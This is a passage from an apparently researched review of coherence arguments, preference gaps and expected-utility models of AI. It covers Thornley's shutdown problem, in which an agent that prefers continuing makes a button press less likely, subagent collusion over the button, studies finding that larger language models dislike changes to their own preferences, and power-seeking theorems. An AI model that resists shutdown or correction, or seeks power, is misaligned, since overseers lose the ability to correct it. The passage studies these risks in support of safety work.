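The argument uses ten principles, including backward induction, the method of predicting one's later choices and working back from them. Gustafsson also considers the objection that an agent can safely give up the egg if it knows it has a settled habit of keeping the album in such cases. He replies that the case for precaution makes no assumption about what the agent expects to do. The habit would matter only if breaking it were irrational, and Decision-Tree Separability rules that out. So the case for completeness depends heavily on the claim that a rational agent ignores the options it has already passed up.

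### Remembering what one has turned down

Thornley rejects that claim. His agent follows a policy of never taking an option that it likes less than one it has already turned down. In Chang's pump, an agent that has swapped the egg (A) for the album (B) has turned down A. It likes A− less than A, so it refuses the second swap and keeps the album. It ends up with either the egg or the album and never with A−. Because it doesn't prefer A− to B, it gives up nothing it would rather have by refusing.

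Thornley also proves that the policy never forces an agent to act against its preferences if the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows what offers are coming, and it can reason backwards from its later choices. Suppose the agent has turned down X and now has to choose between Y and Z. It likes Y less than X, so the policy requires it to take Z. This would go against its preferences only if it preferred Y to Z. But then, by transitivity, it would also like Z less than X. Both remaining options would be worse than X, and an agent that foresaw this would never have turned X down.

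The sequence of four offers is harder for Thornley's policy to handle than Chang's pump is. At offer 1 the agent hasn't turned anything down, so the policy gives it no guidance. If it expects to take the album at offer 3, it may see offer 1 as a choice between the egg less a dollar and the album. It has a preference gap between those two, so it may accept. To avoid the loss, it has to compare whole plans and notice that refusing everything ends with the egg at no cost. Once it has refused offer 1, the policy protects it. It won't take the egg less 2 dollars after refusing the egg less 1, and it won't take the album less a dollar after refusing the album.

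Gustafsson would object that such an agent lets sunk costs influence it. This objection has some force as a claim about rationality, but much less as a prediction about AI systems, because a system can easily record the offers it has refused, and one with gaps in its preferences has a good reason to consult that record. The title of the online post *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* summarizes this complaint.

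### Petersen's rule and what it costs

Sami Petersen turned the idea into theorems in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023). His rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, applies to whole plans. At any point, the agent may follow a plan if it meets two conditions:

- Among the plans still open, the agent doesn't prefer any other to this one, and it isn't indifferent between this one and a plan that it has ruled out.
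- The agent didn't earlier have an acceptable plan that it prefers to this one.

At the start of Chang's pump, the possible plans end with A, B or A−. The agent prefers A to A−, so it rules out A− and may pick either A or B. If it chooses the album, A is no longer available when the second offer arrives, so A− passes the first condition, but it still fails the second. In the sequence of four offers, the same comparison at the start leaves only the egg and the album.

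Petersen calls an agent invulnerable if its preferences never force it to accept a sure loss, and if it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain by choosing carelessly among permitted options. He proves that agents following his rule are invulnerable, whether they plan afresh at every step or predict their own later choices and work backwards. For agents that plan afresh, the proof for uncertain situations assumes that the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do after it. The proof for agents that reason backwards doesn't need that assumption, but it does need the condition about earlier plans. Petersen shows that without this condition, backward reasoning can still lead an agent with gaps in its preferences into a loss. The results don't require transitive preferences, only that no cycle of preferences contains a strict one.

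The drawback is that the agent's choices depend on its past. Suppose two agents have the same preferences and each owns the album. The first got it as a gift, and the second swapped an egg for it. If someone offers them the egg less a dollar in exchange for the album, the first may accept but the second has to refuse. An observer who saw only the second agent might conclude that it prefers albums. Over a long life, such an agent will turn down many options, and its past might eventually settle every choice, so that it behaves just like an agent with complete preferences.

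Petersen calls this the trammelling concern. For agents that know what choices they may face, he and Eric Chen answer it with an argument rather than a proof. In their example, a hungry and thirsty mule can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water in a different direction. Once it starts walking towards the hay, we can predict that it will end up there, but that doesn't mean it prefers hay, because it could equally well have gone towards the water.

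Petersen proves theorems about an agent that faces choices it never imagined, though they don't cover cases that also involve chance. If the new choices contain no new outcomes, the agent's past choices don't constrain which of the initially acceptable outcomes it can choose. If new outcomes do appear, its past choices can constrain some later ones, as when our agent picks the album and then gets an unexpected offer of the egg less a dollar. But suppose we sort the outcomes into classes so that the agent can compare any two in the same class and no two from different classes. The agent can then always choose freely among at least as many outcomes as there are classes.

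Petersen's limit assumes that the outcomes can be sorted in this way, and often they can't be. Someone may be unable to compare the egg with the album, yet choose the egg plus a million dollars over the album. They can then compare the egg plus a million with either the egg or the album, but still can't compare those two with each other. Most human gaps are probably like this. The limit fits an agent whose gaps can't be closed by improving one of the options.

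*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites both Thornley and Petersen in arguing that rational agents need not maximize expected utility, and that developers could build tool-like systems whose preferences are coherent only locally.

### Gaining by commitment

*Why Not Subagents?* (2023), by John Wentworth and David Lorell, argues that an agent with gaps in its preferences might do better without them, even if nobody can exploit it. In 2019, Wentworth had argued that such agents need not follow dominated strategies, but Nate Soares, another AI safety researcher, persuaded him that he was wrong.

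In their example, John and David share a pizza. They will get several chances to exchange it for another, randomly chosen one, and either of them can veto an exchange. Their utilities are:

| Topping | John | David |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but John vetoes a switch from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes a switch from anchovy to pepperoni. As a pair, they have a gap between anchovy and each of the other two toppings, just as our agent has a gap between the album and each version of the egg.

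Suppose that half the time John and David have mushroom and someone offers them anchovy, and the other half they have anchovy and someone offers them pepperoni. With the vetoes, they end up with mushroom half the time and anchovy half the time, which is worth 1.5 to John and 2 to David. If both agree in advance to give up these vetoes, they get anchovy half the time and pepperoni half the time, which is worth 2 to John and 2.5 to David.

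If the pepperoni offer came twice as often as the anchovy offer, the same agreement would replace too much of David's anchovy. Wentworth and Lorell solve this by randomizing. David gives up his veto with probability one half, and the amount of anchovy stays the same again. They argue that something like this works whenever a system prefers one state to another and has a gap between each of them and a third. Such a system has a reason to fill its gaps. A system with no such pattern can be described by a utility function: put states between which it has no preference into the same group, and the groups will fall into a single order. (This gives a ranking of states. Expected utility theory also needs a ranking of gambles.)

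Wentworth and Lorell describe their argument as a sketch and list several conditions. The subagents must agree about which offers are likely, or they may not find a bargain that suits them both. They must also be able to make any contract they like without negotiations breaking down. The model also makes them oddly short-sighted, because they consider the future when they sign the contract but not when they trade. Wentworth and Lorell suggest this could still fit a system whose designer, or training process, sets its preferences beforehand.

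On Thornley's account, an agent facing a gap may choose either option, whereas John and David refuse every exchange they don't jointly prefer. His policy only forbids the agent from ending up with something worse than an option it turned down. With John and David's preferences, his agent could therefore trade mushroom for anchovy, and then anchovy for pepperoni if that offer came, without signing anything, so the vetoes cause the loss in this example.

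Wentworth recognized this difference in the comments on Petersen's post, but he still expected that wherever subagents would agree to a bargain, a single agent with the same gaps would commit to acting the same way. Petersen replied that his theorems rule out any alternative sequence of actions that would predictably leave the agent better off by its own preferences. He asked for an example of a commitment that the agent itself would strictly prefer, rather than a set of negotiating subagents. Wentworth said he had never worked through the mathematics. So the argument looks sound for committees whose members have vetoes, but nobody in that exchange gave an example of it working against an agent that follows Petersen's rule.

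### Gambles across a gap

Gaps cause a different kind of trouble when the agent has to evaluate gambles. Lederman imagines a consumer who wants more apples and more oranges but has no settled exchange rate between them. Write $(a, o)$ for a gain of $a$ apples and $o$ oranges, with negative numbers for losses. The consumer has a gap between $(0,0)$, which is keeping what they have, and $(4,-2)$. They also have one between $(0,0)$ and $(-2,4)$. Now someone offers a coin flip between the two trades. Its average result is

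$$\tfrac12(4,-2) + \tfrac12(-2,4) = (1,1),$$

one more apple and one more orange, which the consumer certainly prefers to $(0,0)$. That suggests taking the gamble. But the consumer will never take the average home. They will get one of the two trades, and they prefer neither of them to keeping what they have.

The reason for refusing relies on a principle that Lederman calls Negative Dominance. Under this principle, an agent that prefers one gamble to another must prefer at least one possible result of the first to at least one possible result of the second. Agents with complete preferences satisfy it under any plausible theory. Lederman proves that, given some other plausible principles, Negative Dominance conflicts with the independence axiom if preferences have gaps over a rich enough set of outcomes. The set must include cases like the one above, in which the average of two incomparable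 trades is a clear improvement. Anyone who treats apples and oranges alike and has real gaps between them will face such cases.

This is not a money pump, because a consumer who takes the coin flip doesn't end up with something they like less than what they had, though they don't prefer it either. Still, the problem arises only for agents with gaps. Lederman would keep both the gaps and Negative Dominance and give up independence, and he proves that such a theory is consistent. Giving up independence moves the agent further from expected utility maximization. In Yudkowsky's switch example, violating independence led to lost pennies, though the person in that example could compare all the gambles.

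### Agents that don't mind being shut down

Thornley hopes to use preference gaps to build agents that shut down when someone presses a button, don't try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursue their goals competently. *The shutdown problem* (2024) presents a theorem about why such agents are difficult to build and uses it to find a solution.

Thorstad (2026) sets out the theorem's assumptions in detail in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. Suppose there is a 50% chance that someone presses the shutdown button if the agent leaves it alone, and the agent can lower that chance to 10% or raise it to 90%. If the agent prefers what it expects from continuing to run over what it expects from shutting down, it makes a press less likely, because this raises its chance of the better prospect from 50% to 90%. If it prefers what it expects from shutting down, it makes a press more likely.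 Only an agent with no preference between the two prospects has no such reason to interfere.

The proof assumes that the agent's preferences are transitive and don't depend on what other options are available, that it prefers higher chances of better things, and that it doesn't mind shifting probability between things it is indifferent between. It also assumes that the agent reasons backwards from its later choices and cares about manipulating the button only because of what follows. It does not assume that the agent's preferences are complete.

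Thorstad objects that in the theorem's setup, nobody has asked the agent to shut down. A request is evidence that carrying on could do serious harm, and an agent that cares at all about such harm may then prefer to stop. An agent that cares about people's wishes may also dislike interfering with the shutdown button after a request, which would violate the theorem's last assumption. Thorstad gives the example of his dog, which drops food it has found on the pavement when told to, even though it would rather eat it. The theorem therefore supports worries about catastrophe only if we also assume that the agent cares little about human wishes or harm. This objection is fair, although Thornley aimed to design an agent that is safe even if its goals are wrong.

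Making the agent indifferent between U and P would hardly help. Any improvement to one side breaks indifference, so one extra coin available to an agent that keeps running would give it a reason to protect itself. A gap can remain despite the extra coin, so Thornley proposes training agents to have preferences only between possible histories of the same length. Such an agent prefers five coins to four in a history of two steps, but has no preference between five coins in two steps and fifty coins in five steps. No improvement removes these gaps, so if the agent can compare any two histories of the same length, the histories of each length form a class of the kind that Petersen's limit requires.

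Wentworth worries about what happens when the outcome is uncertain. He pictures the agent as two subagents, one that cares about what happens if the button is pressed and one that cares about what happens if it isn't. In some situations a press would help the first a lot and hurt the second a little, and in others the reverse holds. If the subagents bargain, the agent will sometimes cause a press and sometimes prevent one, and both subagents will gain on average. This is much like Lederman's coin flip, where each result alone is no improvement but the average is. Petersen answered that Thornley's proposal includes further requirements to prevent such choices. One is, roughly, that the agent must not mind shifting probability between histories of different lengths. But he agreed that collusion between subagents looked like the main obstacle to creating gaps by combining them.

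Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026) have trained agents along these lines, in work that Thorstad describes. The agents move around small gridworlds, collecting coins, and can press a button that makes the game longer. The training reward discourages them from always choosing the same length. Cullen and colleagues then score two things. Neutrality measures how evenly the agent spreads its choices over the possible lengths $l$:

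$$-\sum_{l} \Pr(l)\,\log_2 \Pr(l).$$

With two lengths, an even split scores 1 and a 90–10 split about 0.47. Usefulness is the number of coins the agent collects at each length, divided by the most any policy could expect to collect in that time, and averaged over the lengths the agent chooses. The trained agents came close to the maximum on both measures. This shows that reinforcement learning can produce competent behaviour without a preference for lasting longer, at least in very simple worlds. It doesn't show whether such preference gaps would survive in the kind of system Wentworth and Lorell describe, which plans far ahead and can modify itself.

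Thorstad argues that this design sacrifices too much performance. Suppose an agent can collect 1 coin in a short game, or 100 if it presses the button to lengthen the game. An ordinary agent presses the button. A perfectly neutral one presses it half the time and averages 50.5 coins, yet its Usefulness score is perfect, because it collects every coin it can in whatever time it has. The neutral agent gives up more coins when the longer game offers more. Thorstad compares it to someone who reasons that they will be better off not paying their taxes whether or not they go to jail, and forgets that not paying affects whether they go. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense, and think the expected number of coins captures that sense better. The training is meant to stop a system from extending its own running time in order to do more good,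 so how much a real system would lose depends on how often it could do more good that way.

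## Whether maximizing expected utility predicts anything about behaviour

The coherence argument concludes that every sufficiently capable AI system behaves as if it maximizes expected utility. In 2018, Rohin Shah objected that even if this is true, we could infer almost nothing from it about what such a system will do, because any behaviour maximizes some utility function.

### The robot that only twitches

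Shah's example is a robot that does nothing but twitch. Suppose it can twitch left or right and does so three times, which makes eight possible histories. If it in fact goes left, right, left, we can define a utility function over whole histories:

$$U(h) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } h = (\text{left, right, left}) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The robot now achieves the highest possible utility. The same construction works for a chess program or a stone. If chance affects what happens, we assign utility 1 to every history in which the robot always moves as its policy prescribes, and 0 to all others. Following the policy then has an expected utility of 1, the maximum.

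Money-pump arguments don't work against preferences over whole histories. As in Thornley's ice cream example, an agent with such preferences can want any sequence of trades, including one that ends where it began.

The twitching robot also has no use for power. If it breaks down after the second twitch, we assign utility 1 to the history that includes the breakdown. A robot whose utility increased with each twitch would benefit from spare parts and a secure electricity supply. Both robots maximize expected utility, so that property can't be what makes the second one worrying.

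Shah suggests thinking of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem as a way to describe choices compactly. Listing an agent's choice between every pair of 500 outcomes takes 124,750 entries. If its preferences are complete and transitive, a ranking of the 500 outcomes is enough, and if they also satisfy the other axioms, 500 numbers determine its choices between infinitely many lotteries too. This makes the description much shorter when the outcomes are things like fruit, which come up repeatedly. But a complete history of the world happens at most once, so a utility function over histories can be as long as a list of everything the agent would do, and the agent's past behaviour needn't help us predict what it will do next.

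Shah still thinks people may well build goal-directed AI systems, but he bases this on what people want and how training works, not on any theorem about coherence.

The reply *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* grants that every object in the universe maximizes some utility function. It argues that the useful question is when it is a good idea to model something as an expected utility maximizer, and that anything worth modelling this way will seem goal-directed. This seems right. "It twitches" is a better model of a robot that only twitches than any utility function, whereas "it wants to win" is a very good model of a chess program. But we learn which model is better by watching the system or knowing how it was built.

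Another reply is that if training rewards later outcomes, strategies that run in circles score badly, and the system is unlikely to end up valuing one exact sequence of movements. This is also plausible, and the argument then depends on developers rewarding outcomes and on the system coming to care about outcomes as a result.

We also can't determine people's preferences just by observing what they do. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Armstrong and Mindermann showing that, even if we favour simple explanations, we can't rule out that a person always acts to frustrate their own preferences. The same behaviour fits a maximizer of $U$ and a minimizer of $-U$ equally well.

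### A theorem about final states

The obvious repair is to restrict what the utility function may depend on. John Wentworth and David Lorell do this in *A simple toy coherence theorem*, published online in 2024. They use a deterministic MDP, in which the current state and action determine the next state. The agent acts until a final time $T$, and only the final state has value.

Given values for the final states, we can work backwards. The value of being in state $S$ at an earlier time $t$ is the best value still within reach:

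$$V[S,t] = \max_{S' \text{ reachable from } S} V[S',t+1].$$

A policy is optimal exactly when it always moves to a state with the highest value among those it can reach. We exclude the case where all final states are equally valuable, because every policy is then optimal.

Suppose a robot has two moves left before the end of the day. It is in either the office or the lobby, and from either it can go to the stairs or the lift. The stairs lead only to the garage and the lift only to the roof. Its policy is to take the stairs from the office and the lift from the lobby. We look for values that would make this policy optimal.

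1. From the office it could have taken the lift and didn't, so the stairs must be worth at least as much as the lift.
2. From the lobby it could have taken the stairs and didn't, so the lift must be worth at least as much as the stairs.
3. The two are therefore worth the same.
4. The stairs are worth whatever the garage is worth and the lift whatever the roof is worth, so the garage and the roof have equal value.

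The garage and the roof are the only final states, so the policy is optimal only in the trivial case. A robot that took the stairs from both rooms would be acting optimally if the garage had a value of 1 and the roof a value of 0.

Wentworth and Lorell call the pattern in the first two steps an inconsistent revealed preference, meaning that when two states are both available, the policy sometimes picks one and sometimes the other. Each inconsistency makes two final states equal in value, and these equalities can form chains. If the garage and the roof must have equal value, and so must the roof and the basement, then all three must. The theorem is that the policies that are optimal only when all final states have the same value are exactly those whose inconsistencies link all the final states together. Their simplest example is a policy of staying put in a world where the agent could go anywhere.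 In each state, the agent passes up every other state, so all of them must be equally good.

The proof of the other direction sorts the final states into groups that must have equal value. If there is more than one group, the policy's choices between groups never form a cycle, because a cycle would force those groups to have equal value, making them a single group. The groups can therefore be ranked, and numbering them in that order gives values that make the policy optimal.

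The test for coherence is easy to pass. A robot that wavers between the garage and the roof, but never goes to the basement when it could go to either of them, is coherent because its behaviour maximizes expected utility if the garage and the roof are each worth 1 and the basement is worth 0.

### What the restriction assumes

Wentworth and Lorell stress that the lack of rewards along the way is essential. If we can choose the earlier rewards freely, we can reward the agent for whatever it does at each step, and any policy becomes optimal again. They think critics like Shah's readers have misunderstood the claim, though they say Shah himself knew that the objection was misleading in isolation. In their view, coherence is about whether a system maximizes utility over some specific kind of thing, and this is a nontrivial property when the agent acts now to influence something far in the future.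 An incoherent system could still maximize utility, but only if short-range objectives dominate its behaviour.

The state must also contain no record of how the agent reached it. If every state contains a log of all previous moves, no state can be reached from two different predecessors, so the pattern in the robot example never occurs and every policy passes. Real situations usually contain traces of the past, so applying the theorem to them requires deciding which differences between final states the agent may care about. Shah's objection relies on that decision.

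The model also has no uncertainty, so the theorem yields values but no probabilities, and it doesn't establish that the agent averages over outcomes. Wentworth and Lorell say the proof would fail if the agent couldn't observe its current state, because a value for each earlier state would no longer make sense. They expect the result to hold approximately for slightly suboptimal policies. If a policy is only within $\epsilon$ of optimal, an inconsistency forces two values to be within $\epsilon$ of each other, but a chain of ten inconsistencies allows a difference of up to $10\epsilon$.

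They count it as an advantage that the theorem involves no trades or adversaries, since people often object that nobody will try to money-pump an AI. But an agent that is "incoherent" in this sense need not lose anything by its own preferences. A robot that stays put may simply dislike moving. An agent with a preferential gap can also fail the test by sometimes choosing the album over either version of the egg and sometimes the reverse, even if it never follows a dominated strategy.

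A reader commenting on *A simple toy coherence theorem* accepted that a maximizer from the restricted set would be scarier than Shah's robot, but asked why we should expect a superintelligence to come from that set. The theorem describes what agents look like if they steer towards distant outcomes, so it leaves open the original question of whether AI systems will do so.

### Coherence as a pressure

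Grace thinks the important question is where systems tend to end up once they start removing their inconsistencies, and that the debate about what coherence logically implies misses this. Coherence could make some behaviours much more likely than others even if it ruled none out.

Grace also denies that looking coherent from outside is enough. She imagines an AI assistant that signs its user up for a gym at 5 dollars a week, upgrades to a 7-dollar membership with morning classes, and then accepts a dollar discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays 6 dollars for evening access, a dollar more than the original membership cost. If the assistant has three simple internal preferences, for membership, better membership and money, and weighs them differently in each comparison, it has a reason to change, even though an observer could suppose that it wanted exactly this sequence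 of deals. Grace compares this to two couples sitting in parked cars, one enjoying the view and the other unable to agree whether to go to the mountains or the sea. The cars look alike for now, but we'd expect the second one to drive off eventually.

The pressure to become more coherent could come from the agent itself, from the people or processes that create it, or from competition with more coherent agents. Grace guesses that this pressure mostly pushes towards goal-directed behaviour. An agent that can't decide whether a red ball is worth ten blue balls or fifteen will more likely settle on twelve than start to value one particular sequence of balls. An agent that works for something on some days and against it on others also gets less done. Grace compares such an agent to a company that keeps replacing its chief executive with someone who has different plans.

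Shah answered that the argument works if we start with an agent that cares about fairly simple things, but that this already assumes goal-directedness. Grace could accept this, since her agents start with something like preferences and she says that coherence arguments may not apply to a creature without any. She adds a reason to expect a mildly goal-directed system to become more goal-directed.

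She offers these as hypotheses, and she admits that nobody knows how strong the pressure is. People still make the inconsistent choices in the Allais paradox after hundreds of thousands of years of evolution. In *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), a page she wrote for the research group AI Impacts, Grace lists roughly what has to hold before an entity changes itself under this pressure:

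- It can detect the inconsistency.
- The realistic chance of loss is large enough to make the problem a priority.
- The prospect of loss moves it to become coherent, and not to decide that losing the money must have been fine.
- It can alter its own preferences.

An AI system that could read and edit its own code would meet the last condition far more easily than a person. The second condition is harder to meet, because situations in which an inconsistency leads to a loss may be very rare.

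### Whether avoiding exploitation is worth the cost

Suppose an inconsistency costs an agent a penny once in every million decisions. The computing power needed to find and remove it may cost more than that saves. If so, a rational agent would leave it alone. Capable systems might therefore remove the inconsistencies that others are likely to exploit and keep many of the rest. Such a system would not be badly designed, but its choices, taken together, would not fit any utility function over the things it cares about.

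In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, Bales (2023) examines an argument much like the one Thornley attacks, but about exploitation rather than dominated strategies. He concludes that the argument fails, but thinks the way it fails teaches us something about how to model AI systems.

Even if avoiding exploitation were always worthwhile, it would only follow that advanced AI acts as if it maximizes expected utility. This means that some utility function fits the system's behaviour, but that function could concern paperclips, human wishes or the order of a robot's twitches. We can't predict whether the system will seek power without knowing which.

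Maximizing exactly is also impossible for many problems, however strong the pressure. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that many of the decisions people face are computationally intractable, meaning that the work needed to find the best option grows far too quickly with the size of the problem. Their point is about people, but machines face the same growth. With two options at each of 50 steps, there are more than a quadrillion plans, and ten more steps multiply that number by 1,024. Some problems can be solved without checking every plan, but nobody has a method that works for all of them.

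So a real system uses shortcuts, and its behaviour depends on which ones. A common way to allow for this is to assume that the probability of choosing an option $c$ rises with its expected utility:

$$P(c) \propto \exp\left(\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U(c)]\right).$$

The choice is random when $\beta = 0$ and approaches perfect maximization as $\beta$ grows. If one of two options is better by 1 unit, the agent picks it 73% of the time when $\beta = 1$ and over 99% of the time when $\beta = 5$. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that people make systematic mistakes, such as being loss-averse and misjudging small probabilities, which a single number for noisiness can't represent. They call analyses based on expected utility "only weakly informative" about AI behaviour, and would instead study the mechanisms inside a system or the economic and evolutionary pressures on it.

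### Preferences measured in language models

For existing systems, researchers can simply check. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and showed them in pairs to 23 language models. Each model had to answer only "A" or "B", with the two options in both orders. The researchers then fitted a model that gives each outcome an average utility $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$ for its random variation. To find the chance that a language model picks $x$ over $y$, we first measure the gap in average utility against the noise:

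$$z = \frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}.$$

The normal distribution then turns $z$ into a probability, which is 50% when $z$ is 0 and about 84% when $z$ is 1.

The fit improved steadily with scale. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of triples of outcomes formed a cycle, compared with the 25% that coin flips would produce. More capable models also assigned lotteries utilities closer to the average utility of their outcomes, including when the models had to estimate the probabilities themselves, as with an election result. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

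This is surprising if one thinks language models repeat scraps of text. Shah's construction can't explain it, because 500 utilities predict a much larger number of choices that the researchers didn't use to fit them. The results on power are mixed. Larger models gave low rankings to outcomes that would give an AI coercive power, but their moderate liking for other kinds of power didn't change with scale. Larger models also had a stronger dislike than smaller ones of outcomes in which their own preferences had changed. Mazeika and colleagues add that this doesn't show that the models actively resist such changes.

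The study's questions couldn't reveal preferential gaps, which are one kind of incoherence, because the model had to answer "A" or "B". The study therefore used decisiveness as a stand-in for completeness. The elicitation templates in *Mind the Gap* (2026) also let a model answer "equal preference" or "depends / cannot decide".

Later tests give conflicting results on how stable these preferences are. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), transitivity scores ranged from 0.957 to a perfect 1.000, which fits Mazeika and colleagues' result, although a bias towards one position affected choices between nearly identical options. But *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) reports that the wording of the prompt can make individual preferences appear or disappear. Questions with decisive or judgmental words produced stronger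 preferences than questions with aesthetic or psychological ones.

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) looked for incoherence that a fixed list of outcomes can't reveal. If a model prefers A to B, it should also prefer an improved A to B. They took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and wrote seven versions of each, from worst to best, which gave them 100 usable ladders. They compared each version 20 times with each of 30 unrelated statements. A model should choose a better version at least as often as a worse one.

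Across 16 model configurations, the seven results were in the right order only 59.5% of the time on average, although the models picked the better of two versions of the same outcome 97.3% of the time when shown both side by side. Larger models weren't reliably better. Without reasoning, the smallest of three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 25.3%, the middle one 54.1% and the largest 41.3%. When they reasoned first, they scored 58.2%, 74.3% and 58.6%. The models did worst on religion and personal freedom, where people disagree most.

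The score counts even one small dip anywhere in the seven results as a failure but accepts a completely flat line, so a model that didn't respond to the improvements at all would score 100%. Claude Opus 4.6 got the highest score, 80.1%, with curves that Ajayi and colleagues describe as notably flat. A version's position on its ladder also helped to predict choices the researchers had held back. The study makes a good case that a utility function fitted to one list of outcomes may not extend neatly to variations on it, but it is weaker evidence about how incoherent the models are overall.

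Perhaps a model's inconsistent choices come from a mixture of several rankings, each of them consistent. If a third of its answers follow the ranking A, B, C, a third follow B, C, A and a third follow C, A, B, it will choose A over B, B over C and C over A, each two thirds of the time. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) tested this idea on seven models with four kinds of question: which joke is funnier, whom a runaway car should hit, which city is bigger and which isotope lasts longer.

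Chawla and colleagues first checked whether one ranking plus random noise could explain the answers. If it can, and every item is equally noisy, then a language model that chooses A over B 70% of the time and B over C 60% of the time must choose A over C at least 70% of the time. The language models broke this rule by more than chance allows in nearly every case, even when the prompt and the order of the options stayed fixed. Mazeika and colleagues' utility model can also break the rule, because it lets some outcomes be noisier than others, so this result alone doesn't refute it. But their model can't produce a cycle of majority choices, and Chawla and colleagues give an example in which OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete.

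A mixture of rankings often predicted held-out answers better than a single one. Predicting GPT-OSS 20B's answers to the car dilemmas took the equivalent of nearly four rankings, while one was enough for Google's Gemma 4 31B. Chawla and colleagues suggest that this is because models learn conflicting values from the many people who wrote their training data. That can't be the full explanation, since DeepSeek-R1 14B's answers about the populations of American cities took about three rankings to predict, and the correct answers there don't depend on values.

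The preferences that matter most for instrumental convergence concern a system's own survival and resources. In *Beyond Mimicry*, Mikaelson (2025) gave eight models trade-offs involving shutdown, deletion, oversight and reduced computing power, and varied the stakes. Of 48 combinations of a model and a type of trade-off, only 5 showed what Mikaelson counts as meaningful coherence, and 26 showed no detectable trade-off. So a model can have coherent preferences about other subjects without having them about being shut down.

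### Whether the measured preferences guide action

All of these studies record answers to questions. A goal-directed system would also work harder for outcomes it ranks highly. Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested this in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. They fitted utilities for seven models, covering policies and lives saved in different countries, religions and animal species. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices.

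The same models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, technical incident reports and translations for a supposed competition. The prompt said that if the piece won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, which the model had ranked either high or low. Judges who couldn't see the prompt compared a piece written for a high-ranked outcome with one written for a low-ranked outcome. The piece written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance.

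The models wrote better essays when explicitly urged to try hard, winning 76.8% of the time. Essays whose prize would fund something generally harmful won only 40.5% of the time against essays with no sponsor, so consequences could also affect quality. But the model's own ranking of outcomes had no detectable effect. The models might have doubted that the sponsor was real, or they might treat writing well as the whole job whoever benefits, and a better essay is only one of many ways to pursue an outcome. Still, a person's preferences would often show in a case like this, and a utility function that predicted forced choices very well did not detectably predict essay quality.

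### Systematic and random errors

Another approach is to look at how models fail. A system that competently pursues the wrong goal should make the same kind of mistake again and again, while a system without a stable goal should make different ones. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separate the two by splitting a model's error over repeated attempts at the same task:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}.$$

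Suppose the right answer is 0. A model that always answers 3 has a squared bias of 9 and no variance. A model that answers 3 half the time and −3 the other half has no bias and a variance of 9, so the average squared error is 9 for both. Hägele and colleagues call the share of the error that comes from variance "error-incoherence", which is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second.

Researchers ran models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini at least 30 times per question on science and general knowledge tests, programming tasks and multiple-choice questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the random share of their errors. Harder questions lead to longer reasoning, which could explain the pattern, so they also compared attempts at the same question. Attempts with longer than usual reasoning were about as accurate as the others, but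 their errors were more random. Setting a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced the random share for most models, and averaging several attempts reduced it considerably.

The trend with model size was mixed. In the Qwen3 family, random errors made up a smaller share of larger models' errors on easy questions and a somewhat larger share on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small models to imitate an optimizer, a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these models grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, so they seemed to learn which point to aim for sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

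The random share of a model's error can rise even as its random error falls. If squared bias falls from 8 to 1 and variance falls from 8 to 4, the model is more reliable in both respects, but its error-incoherence rises from 50% to 80%. The models in the study are also no longer among the most capable.

Hägele and colleagues argue that we shouldn't expect AI systems to be optimizers by default, because systems that optimize a fixed quantity are extremely rare among all possible systems that change over time. Shah's observation that everything maximizes something is almost the opposite, but both can be true because Shah lets the quantity depend on the whole history. However, developers don't pick systems at random, and training for success could favour optimizers.

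Their tasks also had correct answers, and they saw no meaningful difference between what the training rewarded and what people wanted. If the training objective itself is wrong, they expect that error to dominate as models improve, because random mistakes and failures to learn the objective both shrink. Models could therefore make mostly random errors on exam questions and programming tests and still pursue a badly specified goal more reliably as they became more capable.

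## The theorem that optimal policies tend to seek power

If a system pursues a goal perfectly, its actions depend on the goal, but some actions may serve far more goals than others. Turner and colleagues turned this idea into theorems, published at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2021. They assume an optimal agent in a Markov decision process (MDP) with finitely many states, and ask which actions are optimal for most reward functions.

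Reward in their model depends only on the agent's current state, which excludes utility functions over whole histories, like the one Shah gave his twitching robot. The restriction matters because an agent that grades its actions directly, rather than by their consequences, shows no instrumental convergence without further assumptions, as Turner explained in a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research.

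### Power as an average over goals

*Optimal Farsighted Agents Tend to Seek Power* (Turner, 2019), an early version of the paper, already defined power as the ability to achieve goals in general. Money gives its owner power because it helps with many goals, while someone who is physically restrained can achieve very little.

To measure this for a state $s$, we draw a reward function $R$ at random from some distribution $\mathcal{D}$, work out how well an optimal agent could do from $s$, and average over many draws. In the published version the formula is

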